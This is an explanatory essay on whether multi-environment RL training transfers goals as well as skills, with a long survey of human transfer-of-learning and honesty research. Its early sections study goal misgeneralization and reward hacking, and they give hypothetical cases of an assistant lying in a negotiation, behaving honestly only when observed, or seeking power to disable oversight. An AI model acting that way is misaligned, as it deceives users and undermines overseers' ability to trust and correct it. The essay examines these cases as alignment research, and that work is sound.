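# Does Training on Many Environments Transfer Goals as Well as Skills?

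## What would it mean for a skill or a goal to transfer?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning in one setting has on behaviour in another. Someone who can drive a car learns to drive a truck more quickly, and someone who speaks one language finds a related one easier to learn. Psychologists have studied transfer in people for over a century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now study it in the systems they train, because an AI system learns in settings built by its developers and then has to work outside them.

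Most of this research concerns skills. But a system that keeps its skills in a new setting may use them to pursue a goal its designers never wanted. Experimenters did not start testing whether the intended goal also transfers until the early 2020s.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its *environment* is the setting it acts in, such as a maze, a video game or a copy of a shopping website, together with a way of scoring the result. That score is the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the agent attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make behavior that earned more reward more likely.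 This procedure doesn't give the agent the designers' reasons for the score.

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict enormous amounts of text. Then they *fine-tune* it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples or tasks. RL is part of this second stage. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe how it works. The model gets a prompt, such as a request to fix a bug in a program or build a pivot table in a copy of Excel. It can run code, click buttons or search documents. A grader, often an automatic test or another language model with a marking scheme, then scores the attempt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, defines a training task in much the same way, as a problem, an environment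 and a verification system.

Developers want many of these environments because an agent that practises in only one can do well by memorising what works there. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents trained on a single type of environment tend to overfit its reward structure, adapting to the quirks of its scoring and learning little of wider use. The chip maker Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on 21 environment configurations, spanning mathematics, code, tool use and dialogue. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek model, an automated system built 1,827 environments, and the lab gave robustness as its reason for the variety. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

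*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the aim of training on many environments as a single policy that earns high expected reward across diverse environments, possibly including ones the agent has never seen. This definition measures success by reward, so it reflects what the designers want only as far as the reward captures it. However many environments they build, users will bring situations that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those in training.

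### Near and far

*Near transfer* is transfer to a setting that closely resembles the one where the learning took place, and *far transfer* is transfer to a very different setting. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) illustrate near transfer with a garage mechanic who repairs a new model of car with a familiar engine design, and far transfer with a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics. For Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, studying algebra to get better at geometry aims at near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese aims at far transfer. There is no agreed measure of the distance between settings, though *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) sets out nine dimensions of it. For a coding agent, fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program is presumably near transfer, and haggling with a supplier by email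 is far transfer.

Transfer can also do harm. People learning a new language often carry over the word order of their native one, which Perkins and Salomon call negative transfer. They consider it a minor problem for education, since learners correct such errors with experience. An agent whose network no longer changes after release has fewer opportunities to correct them.

### Four outcomes in a new setting

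Much of the vocabulary for goals comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The *intended objective* is what the designers want the agent to pursue. The *behavioural objective* is the goal the agent appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour, regardless of what it was trained for. A *proxy goal* is one that earns high reward in training but diverges from the intended objective elsewhere. In the paper's best-known experiment, an agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level kept running there after the researchers moved the coin.

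*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more everyday example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, developers train an assistant to arrange Alice's social life. Alice likes to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant books restaurants. This behaviour fits both the intended objective, "arrange meetings where Alice prefers", and the proxy goal, "arrange meetings in restaurants". When the pandemic arrives, Alice wants to see her friend Bob by video call.

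| | The intended goal carries over | The intended goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The skill carries over | The assistant asks Alice how she wants to meet and sets up the video call. | The assistant finds a good table and talks Alice out of the video call. |
| The skill does not carry over | The assistant tries to set up the video call but sends Bob a dead link. | The assistant tries to book a table, at a restaurant that has closed. |

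Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but not the intended goal, and a *capability failure* when the skill itself breaks down. In a capability failure, the goal has little effect on the result and is hard to identify. If the assistant had produced only garbled messages, nobody could tell whether it was trying to book a restaurant or arrange a video call. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is able to do the intended task in the new setting. An assistant that books a table because it has no way to place video calls therefore has a capability failure.

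Langosco and colleagues also defined the distinction mathematically, by comparing two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did. The first, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), is the probability of τ if the agent was pursuing some reward function R, averaged over many candidates, where η(R) is the weight each candidate has before anyone looks at the behaviour. The second, p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), is the probability of τ under a collection of policies d that pursue nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low in the new setting while p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. In a test on a small grid, a policy that reliably travelled to where its target used to be was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as a policy that found the target wherever it was. A policy that got stuck scored about 0.07. The sums quickly become intractable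 in large environments, as the team concedes, so in practice researchers judge by eye or use simpler statistics.

Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the scoring they actually use, and the behaviour that results. When the scoring doesn't match what the designers want, the agent may engage in *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In goal misgeneralization, the agent's behaviour departs from what the scoring rewards, which can happen even when every score in training was correct.

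### Why competent failure is the greater worry

Shah and colleagues show a failure of skill transfer and a failure of goal transfer in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner, a bot that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map but lost little reward. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. Its score ended far below zero, while random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent kept following even though it could observe its own past rewards.

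Langosco and colleagues state that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents. The usual remedy of making the agent more capable may also backfire. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that rates those results. Better predictions reduce blunders, but if the ratings are systematically off, they also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

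This argument is about how bad a failure can get, and it doesn't show how often each kind occurs. Incompetent systems already do plenty of damage, for instance in predictive policing and medicine. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so those examples are poor evidence of how often it occurs.

### Three things that "goal" can mean

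So far "goal" has meant whatever the agent's behaviour seems to aim at. For language models, the word has at least three meanings, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

An agent's "goal" can mean three things. The first is the task someone gives it, such as Alice asking it to arrange a meeting with Bob. The second is the standing values that limit how it does any task. For example, it should not lie to Alice or pass her diary to strangers, whatever she has asked for. The third is its final motive, which is what it is ultimately after when it does the task and respects the limits. That might be Alice's interests or a good rating from her, or the agent may have no single motive.

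Suppose Alice now asks the assistant to negotiate her rent, which it has never done. It understands the request and works hard to get a lower rent, so the task has transferred. But it invents a rival offer from another landlord. It never lied to anyone when scheduling, so the standing value of honesty has not transferred. A second assistant negotiates honestly, but only because it expects Alice to read the emails. Both the task and the values appear to have transferred, but its motive may be quite different from the one its designers intended, and it might lie if it expected nobody to read the emails.

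The literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, is divided in a similar way. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that researchers use "alignment" to mean reliable performance of tasks, good effects on society, or the absence of dangerous aims in what a system optimizes for. The first and third senses closely match the task and the final motive, but the second is broader than an agent's standing values. They also argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is more reliable at its tasks, but if its underlying aims are bad, it is also better equipped to pursue them.

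The final motive is the most contested of the three. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require an inner goal, only that an observer can describe the behaviour as solving some task well. Ngo and colleagues' term "internally represented goals" is stricter, because the agent must consistently choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They called it an open question how far existing systems without an explicit planner do this. A system could have a behavioural objective without having a single motive behind it.

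### Why a goal is harder to observe than a skill

We can measure a skill with a test. If an agent repairs 80 of 100 unfamiliar programs without having seen the answers, it can repair programs of that sort. A better prompt or a little fine-tuning might raise the score, so the score is a lower bound on the agent's skill. A goal is harder to measure because it is a pattern in what the agent would do across many situations, most of which nobody has tested, and many goals can fit the same behaviour.

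The algebra of Langosco and colleagues makes the difficulty exact. After watching a trajectory τ, the odds between two candidate goals R₁ and R₂ are

P(R₁ | τ) / P(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] × [η(R₁) / η(R₂)].

If both goals call for the same actions in every situation observed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so a thousand restaurant bookings provide no more evidence than ten. Only a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, changes the odds. Researchers met the same problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Some of the ambiguity there is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best actions unchanged. The ambiguity is a problem when two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed but to different behaviour in some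 other situation.

The problem is worse for final motives, because an agent may have its own reasons to behave well when observed. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares an agent that wants reward for its own sake, one that seeks reward as a way to gain long-term power, and one with a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. All three could behave identically in training. After release, the power-seeking agent might try to disable the systems that oversee it, while the agent with the patchwork of habits is unlikely to. *From Personas to Intentions*, a forum post on the study of model motives, therefore calls for evidence beyond ordinary behaviour, both from measurements inside the network and from interventions for which rival explanations predict different results.

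Suppose developers train one agent on many environments and then place it in a setting unlike any of them, where a proxy goal and the intended objective call for different actions. How often does the agent still act competently? When it does, how often does it pursue its user's task, follow the values its designers meant it to have, and act from the motive they hoped for? As the developers add training environments, do those rates rise as fast as competence does?

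## How far do human skills transfer beyond what was practised?

Psychologists began to measure transfer to test a belief about schooling. At the start of the twentieth century, many educators held that Latin and other hard subjects strengthen general powers such as attention and memory, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. *Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) traces this doctrine of *formal discipline* back to ancient Greece. If the doctrine is true, the difficulty of what people practise matters more than its content.

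### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on one task, trained them on another and then repeated the first test. In one experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this training, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every capital A on a sheet of 500 capitals. Their accuracy rose most for words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, pairs that included one of the practised letters. If the practice had sharpened a general power of observation, they should have improved about equally on every test.

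A participant in another experiment spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. Their time for a set of pages fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and their errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, they became only 3% faster, and their errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two share *identical elements*, such as a fact, a letter to look for or a habit of eye movement. On this theory, learning addition helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition, and learning Latin helps with French because the two languages have many facts in common. Transfer should shrink as the overlap shrinks, and there should be none without overlap, even if people call both abilities by the same name, such as "memory".

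Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that their experiments were crude. Many had a single participant, and the pages used before and after training differed in difficulty. But later cases fit the prediction well. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a college student who practised memorising strings of digits for over a year and went from about seven digits to 70 or more. He knew a great deal about running, so he grouped the digits into race times. For example, he remembered 3591 as a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about seven.

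The theory puts no clear limits on what counts as an "element". In a related experiment on estimating areas, one participant learned to correct for a tendency to err in one direction, and the researchers counted that habit of thought as an identical element. If a habit of thought qualifies, an abstract principle might too, and two tasks that look nothing alike could then share an element. A defender of the theory could also explain any case of transfer by finding a shared element afterwards.

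Principles do seem to carry over to new conditions. In an experiment that the psychologist Charles Judd described in 1908, two groups of children threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. One group had learned how water bends light, which makes the target appear to be somewhere it isn't. The groups did equally well at 12 inches. When the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches, the group that had learned how water bends light did much better. Both groups had the same throwing practice, so the explanation must have made the difference.

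### Noticing that old knowledge applies

Even people who have the right idea may not think of using it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving*, using psychologist Karl Duncker's radiation problem. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would leave the tumour intact. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small units that converge on it along different roads.

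According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people found the solution without any story, and about 30% found it after reading about the general. Roughly another 50% succeeded when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. So about 80% could use the story, but most of them needed the hint.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who ran similar experiments, explain that before the hint a person has to both notice the analogy and apply it, while after the hint they only have to apply it. The large jump in success therefore shows that the main difficulty is noticing the analogy.

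A second example helps. Suppose people also read about firefighters who put out an oil-well fire with many small hoses, and then compare the two stories. The soldiers and the hoses differ, so the comparison draws attention to what the stories share, the idea of weak forces converging on one point. Bransford and Schwartz cite follow-up experiments from 1983 as evidence that meeting an idea in several contexts increases transfer. In those experiments, people who stated the shared idea clearly when they compared the stories were the most likely to solve the radiation problem. But in one later experiment, only about half of the people who compared three analogous problems solved the next one.

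### Nine dimensions of distance

Very little changed between the fortress story and the tumour problem except the subject, so the transfer is less far than it looks. Barnett and Ceci developed a taxonomy to make such differences explicit, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* Three of its nine dimensions describe what is transferred: the kind of skill, from a fixed procedure to a general principle; the change in performance that the researchers look for, such as greater speed or a better approach; and the demands on memory. The other six describe how the two contexts differ. The radiation experiment falls on the nine dimensions roughly as follows.

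| Dimension | The radiation experiment without a hint |
|---|---|
| Learned skill | A general strategy, to converge from several directions |
| Performance change | Whether the person finds the strategy at all |
| Memory demands | High, because the person must recall the story, see that it is relevant and adapt it |
| Knowledge domain | Far, from warfare to medicine |
| Physical context | Near, the same laboratory |
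| Temporal context | Near, the same session |
| Functional context | Near, two exercises set by an experimenter |
| Social context | Near, the person works alone both times |
| Modality | Near, a written story and a written problem |

The contexts are far apart on only one of the six dimensions, yet most people still missed the connection. A surgeon who had to remember the general's tactics years later, in an operating theatre with colleagues waiting, would face a gap on nearly all six. The hint more than doubles the success rate by changing only the memory demands.

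*Brief Strategy Training in Aging* applies the same taxonomy to training and draws from it three conditions that favour transfer: people learn a general principle and apply it to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and the new task requires little recall. The training taught people how memory works and had them practise linking names to faces. Afterwards they also recalled names and occupations better, while the control group did not improve. The taxonomy classifies skills, so whether honesty in one situation carries over to another is a separate question, studied in other experiments.

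### The low road and the high road

Perkins and Salomon distinguish two kinds of transfer. In *low-road transfer*, someone has practised a skill so often, and in such varied circumstances, that a new situation with familiar features triggers it automatically. For example, a fluent reader can read an unfamiliar newspaper without thinking about how to read. In *high-road transfer*, someone deliberately abstracts a principle from one case and looks for other places to use it.

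A learner may ask while studying an idea where else it could be useful, or may search memory for something similar when facing a new problem. Comparing two stories encourages the first kind of search. The radiation problem requires the second, and participants who get the hint have much less searching to do.

This helps explain why schools get uneven results. In *Teaching for Transfer* (1988), Perkins and Salomon criticise the "Bo Peep theory", the hope that knowledge will transfer by itself, as the sheep in the nursery rhyme come home by themselves. Reading, writing and arithmetic usually transfer, and children practise them constantly in many settings. But much of what students learn is "inert", meaning that they can produce it in a quiz but don't use it to think through a new problem.

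Perkins and Salomon recommend that teachers encourage low-road transfer by making practice resemble the situations where students will need the skill, and high-road transfer by pointing out general principles and their other uses. Research on Logo, a programming language for children, illustrates the second method. Many early studies found that Logo lessons did not improve children's problem-solving elsewhere, but often the children hadn't learned much Logo either. According to the National Research Council, one team taught the general steps of finding and fixing an error and told the children that these steps would also help them write directions for other people. The share of correct directions rose from 33% to 55%.

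### Can training improve the mind in general?

Cognitive training is a modern descendant of the doctrine of formal discipline. This multibillion-dollar industry sells exercises and games as a way to improve general mental ability. In 2019 Sala and colleagues carried out a second-order meta-analysis of studies of such training, which combined the results of 14 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many experiments. It covered 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 participants. The programmes included memory exercises, video games, music lessons and chess.

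Gobet and Sala report the results as differences between trained and untrained people, in standard deviations. They found near transfer: people who practise memory tasks, for example, generally get better at other memory tasks. For far transfer the average difference was 0.12, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. This small benefit disappeared after the researchers corrected for placebo effects and for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. People who believe they are receiving a valuable treatment may try harder, so the researchers kept only studies whose control group did some other activity instead of nothing. The corrected average was 0.00, and the averages for individual programmes ranged from −0.03 to 0.02.

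Sala and colleagues tested whether the average hides some programmes that work, and found no more variation between the programmes than chance would produce. People easily underestimate how much variation that is. Gobet and Sala describe a textbook example in which a computer drew the results of 30 imaginary studies at random from a population with a single true correlation of 0.33 between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The correlations in the studies ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. The link appeared to be stronger in large organisations, where 83% of the studies found a significant correlation, than in small ones, where 50% did.

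The corrected figure for chess is based on only three samples, compared with 70 for the memory training figures. Strong chess players score above average on tests of mental ability, but this may be because people with high ability are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

The evidence from sport is similar. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024) discusses a review of commercial devices for training perception and attention. The review found only one study that measured the effect on a sporting task. In that study, nine football players who had trained with the device got better ratings for passing from their coaches than seven who had done something else, but they did no better at dribbling or shooting. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 16 players, all from one team, and found an improvement in only one of three skills.

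Barnett and Ceci warned against this kind of averaging well before the 2019 analysis. They argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that no single effect size can describe far transfer, because studies that count as "far" differ on so many dimensions that their results aren't comparable. They also argued that a century of research contains substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, and that the critical conditions for many important questions remain untested.

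The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sala and colleagues had good reason to give a single estimate for cognitive training, because they checked whether their programmes differed in effect and found that they didn't. But these programmes mostly exercise an ability in order to improve it, rather than teaching a principle and testing whether people can use it elsewhere, as the dart experiment did. The null result is therefore strong evidence against the view that the mind works like a muscle, but little evidence about high-road transfer, in which people apply a principle to a new situation. A review on the forum LessWrong, *transfer learning in humans*, reports far transfer from longer courses, lasting one or two semesters, in subjects such as decision-making and basic statistics. Its author spent only about 20 hours on the literature and read ten papers in full, so this evidence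 is tentative and needs following up.

### What should count as transfer?

In *Transfer on Trial* (1993), the psychologist Douglas Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. By this standard, he argued, most studies find no transfer, and the rest find it only by using very loose criteria. A person who solves the radiation problem after a hint, for instance, has largely followed an instruction. Detterman concluded that transfer is rare and depends on how similar the two situations are, a view close to Thorndike's.

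Bransford and Schwartz reply that the usual tests of transfer are too narrow. They compare the participants to a sequestered jury, because participants have to solve a problem at the first attempt with no books, colleagues or feedback. Employers expect new recruits to be able to learn the job, not to know everything on the first day. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose to measure transfer as *preparation for future learning*, by how quickly or how well people learn something new.

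*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) describes a study in which fifth-graders and college students had to write a plan to save the bald eagle in their state. Both groups failed badly. None of the college students mentioned that young eagles imprint on the humans who feed them. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what threatens their young. Schwartz and his colleagues later gave the task to school principals. Their plans were mostly unworkable too, but they doubted their own analogies with other animals and began searching online for information.

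The college students were also about a decade older, so their better questions may not be due to education, and nobody checked whether those questions led to faster learning. A second, more convincing experiment compared three groups of college students studying theories of memory. One group summarised a textbook chapter and then heard a lecture. Another looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments and then heard the same lecture. The third worked on the data twice and had no lecture. All three groups then predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had both worked on the data and heard the lecture did much better than the other two groups. Working on the data had prepared them to learn from the lecture, and a test without the lecture would not have shown this.

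In research on computer skills, people who already knew one text editor benefited from that knowledge much more on their second day with a new editor than on their first. Schwartz and colleagues add that old habits often interfere at first and help only after some practice.

This is a good argument against relying on one-off tests, but it doesn't show that far transfer is common, because the lecture was on the same subject as the data and text editors are similar to each other. Preparation for future learning may extend further than direct application, but these experiments don't show how far.

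### What varied practice does

If people tend to learn what they practise, an obvious remedy is to vary the practice. *How Variability Shapes Learning and Generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) separates four kinds of variation that researchers often lump together. Take a child learning the word "dog". *Numerosity* is how many dogs the child sees. *Heterogeneity* is how much those dogs differ, and it is higher if they include a chihuahua and a Great Dane than if they are all Labradors. *Situational diversity* is how much the surroundings vary when the child meets the same dogs, for instance at home or in the park. *Scheduling* is the order of the examples, such as whether dogs and cats alternate or come in separate blocks.

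Variation helps because it shows the learner what doesn't matter. A child who has seen only brown dogs can't tell whether a dog has to be brown, and seeing ten more brown dogs won't help. Variation can improve physical skills too. In *Specific and Varied Practice of Motor Skill* (Kerr and Booth, 1978), some eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target three feet away and others at targets two and four feet away. On a final test at three feet, the second group was more accurate, although it had never practised at that distance.

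Uniform practice can leave people worse off than no practice. In an experiment that the National Research Council describes, people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. One group first solved five problems that could all be solved the same way: fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The next problems also had an easier solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, for example, one can get 20 units by filling the first jar and pouring off 3. Of the adults who had done the five problems, 74% kept using the long method, while none of the adults who had skipped them used it.

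People usually learn more slowly at first when practice is varied, so a teacher who judges a method by how well students do during practice may choose the wrong one. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, warn that performance during practice is an imperfect indicator of learning.

In *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested 241 people on a computer game. Players planted sunflowers to collect energy from moving suns, and planted pea shooters to stop zombies. For some players the rules were fixed, so red suns, for example, were always the fastest. For others the meaning of the colours and sizes changed every 50 moves, but the screen always showed the current rules. After five rounds, half the players switched to the other version.

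Switching versions lowered players' scores by about 0.39 standard deviations relative to those of players who stayed with the same version, particularly when the switch was from fixed rules to changing ones. Their speed adapted better and soon matched that of players who had been on the new version all along. In the main analysis, players with changing rules were not significantly worse or slower during the first five rounds, although variation was expected to hinder them.

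The final test in the beanbag, water-jar and computer-game experiments was another version of the task people had practised. The results are evidence that varied practice widens the range of conditions in which a skill works, and that uniform practice can narrow it. None of the experiments tested whether varied practice at one task, such as throwing beanbags from several distances, makes people better at a different task.

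## Do people's goals and values carry over from one situation to another?

Research on transfer in people is almost entirely about skills. The experimenters chose the goal, such as marking words or hitting an underwater target, and assumed that participants would adopt it in the second task too. Evidence about goals and values has to come from other parts of psychology, mainly studies of honesty, moral education and the motives behind learned actions.

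Philosophers who write about character distinguish two kinds of regularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates with temperance. A temperate person shows *stability* by eating moderately at restaurants week after week, and *consistency* by also drinking moderately and by eating moderately at home, at airports and alone. Stability resembles near transfer, and consistency resembles far transfer.

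### Cheating at school and at play

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and secretly recorded who took them. In one test, the researchers copied the children's exam papers overnight, then returned the originals with an answer key for the children to mark their own work. They then compared each paper with its copy to see who had changed answers. In another test, children had to write marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very high score meant that a child had peeped. Other tests let children pocket coins or exaggerate their athletic results.

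*Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (Croom, 2015) reports that the wider project, which also covered altruism and self-control, used 33 tests on 10,865 children aged 8 to 16 in 23 communities. The correlation between any two tests averaged about 0.20, on a scale where 1 means that one result perfectly predicts the other and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. At that level, children's results on one test account for only about 4% of the variation in their results on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn separate habits of honesty for separate situations, and that a habit carries over only as far as the situations are alike. Their conclusion is close to Thorndike's theory of identical elements, applied to morals.

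The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used such findings, along with experiments on helping, to argue that most people don't have broad traits such as honesty or compassion. They accepted that people have narrow, stable ones. Croom objects that a correlation of 0.20 is still above zero, and that a single test is a noisy measure because a child may be tired or distracted that day. Averaging several tests removes some of the noise. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, two separate batteries of *k* tests each should correlate at

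*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.20 and *k* = 5, the result is 0.56. Combined scores in the original data reached similar correlations. For example, a child's total altruism score correlated 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

Under the same assumptions, a child's average score on five tests has an expected correlation of *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), or about 0.33, with the child's behaviour in one new situation. With an unlimited number of tests, the correlation rises only to √*r*, about 0.45, which accounts for 20% of the variation. A long record therefore describes a child's average honesty fairly well but predicts behaviour on the next occasion only weakly. Some of the unexplained 80% is chance, and some is the effect of the situation on that particular child.

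The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the deceit data in 1963 and found a modest general factor, a single tendency towards honesty that showed up across the tests. Croom adds that children are less consistent than adults, so the results may understate how well values carry over in adults.

A low correlation between acts also doesn't prove that the goal behind them changed. A child who cheats on an exam and hands in a lost coin may want the teacher's approval both times. In a 1969 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Both groups were able to help, so the difference wasn't one of skill. Harman and Doris take the result as evidence that compassion is not a broad trait. The psychologists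 John Sabini and Maury Silver think that fear of embarrassment held people back, in which case the participants may have been equally compassionate in both situations.

People may help more often outside the laboratory. An analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents. But on average, fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders at each incident intervened.

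### From the laboratory to public transport

Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) asked in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* whether adults who cheat in an experiment also cheat in ordinary life. They recruited passengers getting off public transport in a large French city. To measure fare-dodging, they asked the passengers about it and checked at the end of the experiment whether the passengers had a valid ticket. Dishonesty in the laboratory tasks correlated with fare-dodging.

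Some of the fare dodgers' honesty in the laboratory, however, came from a recent punishment or the prospect of a check, so it would be a mistake to expect it on a bus with no inspector. Fare dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly in the laboratory than other fare dodgers, but not when the researchers gave the task a context. Fare dodgers who cared about their social image cheated less when the experimenter could check their behaviour afterwards.

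Personality questionnaires predict cheating too. Earlier research had established that people who score high on a trait psychologists call honesty-humility cheat less. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies to estimate more precisely how strongly cheating depends on this trait.

All of these studies compare people as they already are. To test transfer, researchers would have to teach people to be honest in one setting and then measure their honesty in another, which none of these studies did.

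### Teaching values to children and adults

Schools have tried to teach values directly. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Social and Character Development Research Consortium, 2010) reports a trial of seven programmes that followed 6,660 pupils in 84 American schools from third to fifth grade. The programmes changed what teachers did, with 68% to 72% of teachers in the programme schools reporting an activity related to the school's character goals, compared with 20% to 36% in the other schools (Education Week, *School & District Management Report Roundup*, 2010). But after three years, the two groups of pupils did not differ in social and emotional competence, behaviour or academic performance.

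The comparison schools taught some character education too, so the trial measured the effect of adding more. Some programmes may also work better than the average. In three randomised trials of one, Positive Action, pupils reported fewer good behaviours as they grew older, but the decline was slower in schools that used it.

The 84-school trial provides little evidence about transfer. The extra lessons didn't measurably improve behaviour even at school, where they were taught, so there was no improvement to carry over elsewhere. The early studies of Logo had the same problem.

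Studies of *behavioural spillover* come closer to a real test. They measure whether people who take up one good behaviour, such as saving electricity, become more likely to take up another, such as saving water. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 effects from 22 studies. People's intentions to do the second thing rose by 0.17 standard deviations, while their behaviour changed by −0.03 and their support for environmental policies by −0.01.

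*More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated this analysis with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. It included only interventions that had changed the first behaviour, along with studies that reminded people of what they had done before, so a failure to learn can't explain the result. The estimated average effect on intentions was 0.15, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between −0.01 and 0.31. For behaviour, the estimate was 0.01, with a range from −0.13 to 0.16. Measuring only intentions would have overstated how much carried over to behaviour.

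For the question of goals, the conditions under which spillover occurs matter more than the average. Maki and colleagues found positive spillover most often when the two behaviours were similar and when the intervention appealed to *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake. Geiger and colleagues found it most often when the intervention left people a choice, gave them a reason or appealed to what is right. They found less of it when money was involved, though the evidence for this ranged from weak to strong.

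People's reasons for a behaviour may explain whether it carries over to another situation. Suppose two households cut their electricity use by the same amount, one to protect the environment and the other to lower its bills. Both then have the chance to buy a sustainable product that costs more than the ordinary one. The first household's goal gives it a reason to buy the product, while the second's gives it a reason not to. People's reasons for the first behaviour affect what they do in a distinguishing situation like this one. The evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways, so it is weaker than evidence from an experiment that gave people different reasons at random.

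### Is the action aimed at anything?

Households can say why they save electricity, although they may be wrong. Psychologists can't ask animals why they act, so they developed a behavioural test called *outcome devaluation*. They make the outcome of a trained action worthless and watch whether the animal keeps performing the action.

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever and let the rats eat pellets freely. They injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, right after eating, and over several pairings these rats came to avoid the pellets. Other rats got the same pellets and injections at separate times, so they kept eating the pellets. Finally, the researchers returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

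If pressing is a *habit*, a response that the sight of the lever triggers, both groups should press equally often, because nothing has weakened the link between the lever and the response. If the rats press to get pellets, those that now dislike pellets should press less, and Adams and Dickinson found that they did. The dispenser had to be empty during the test because, if pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned afresh that pressing leads to something nasty. Without pellets, a rat can only combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. The second group's separate injections rule out the possibility that nausea alone makes rats less active.

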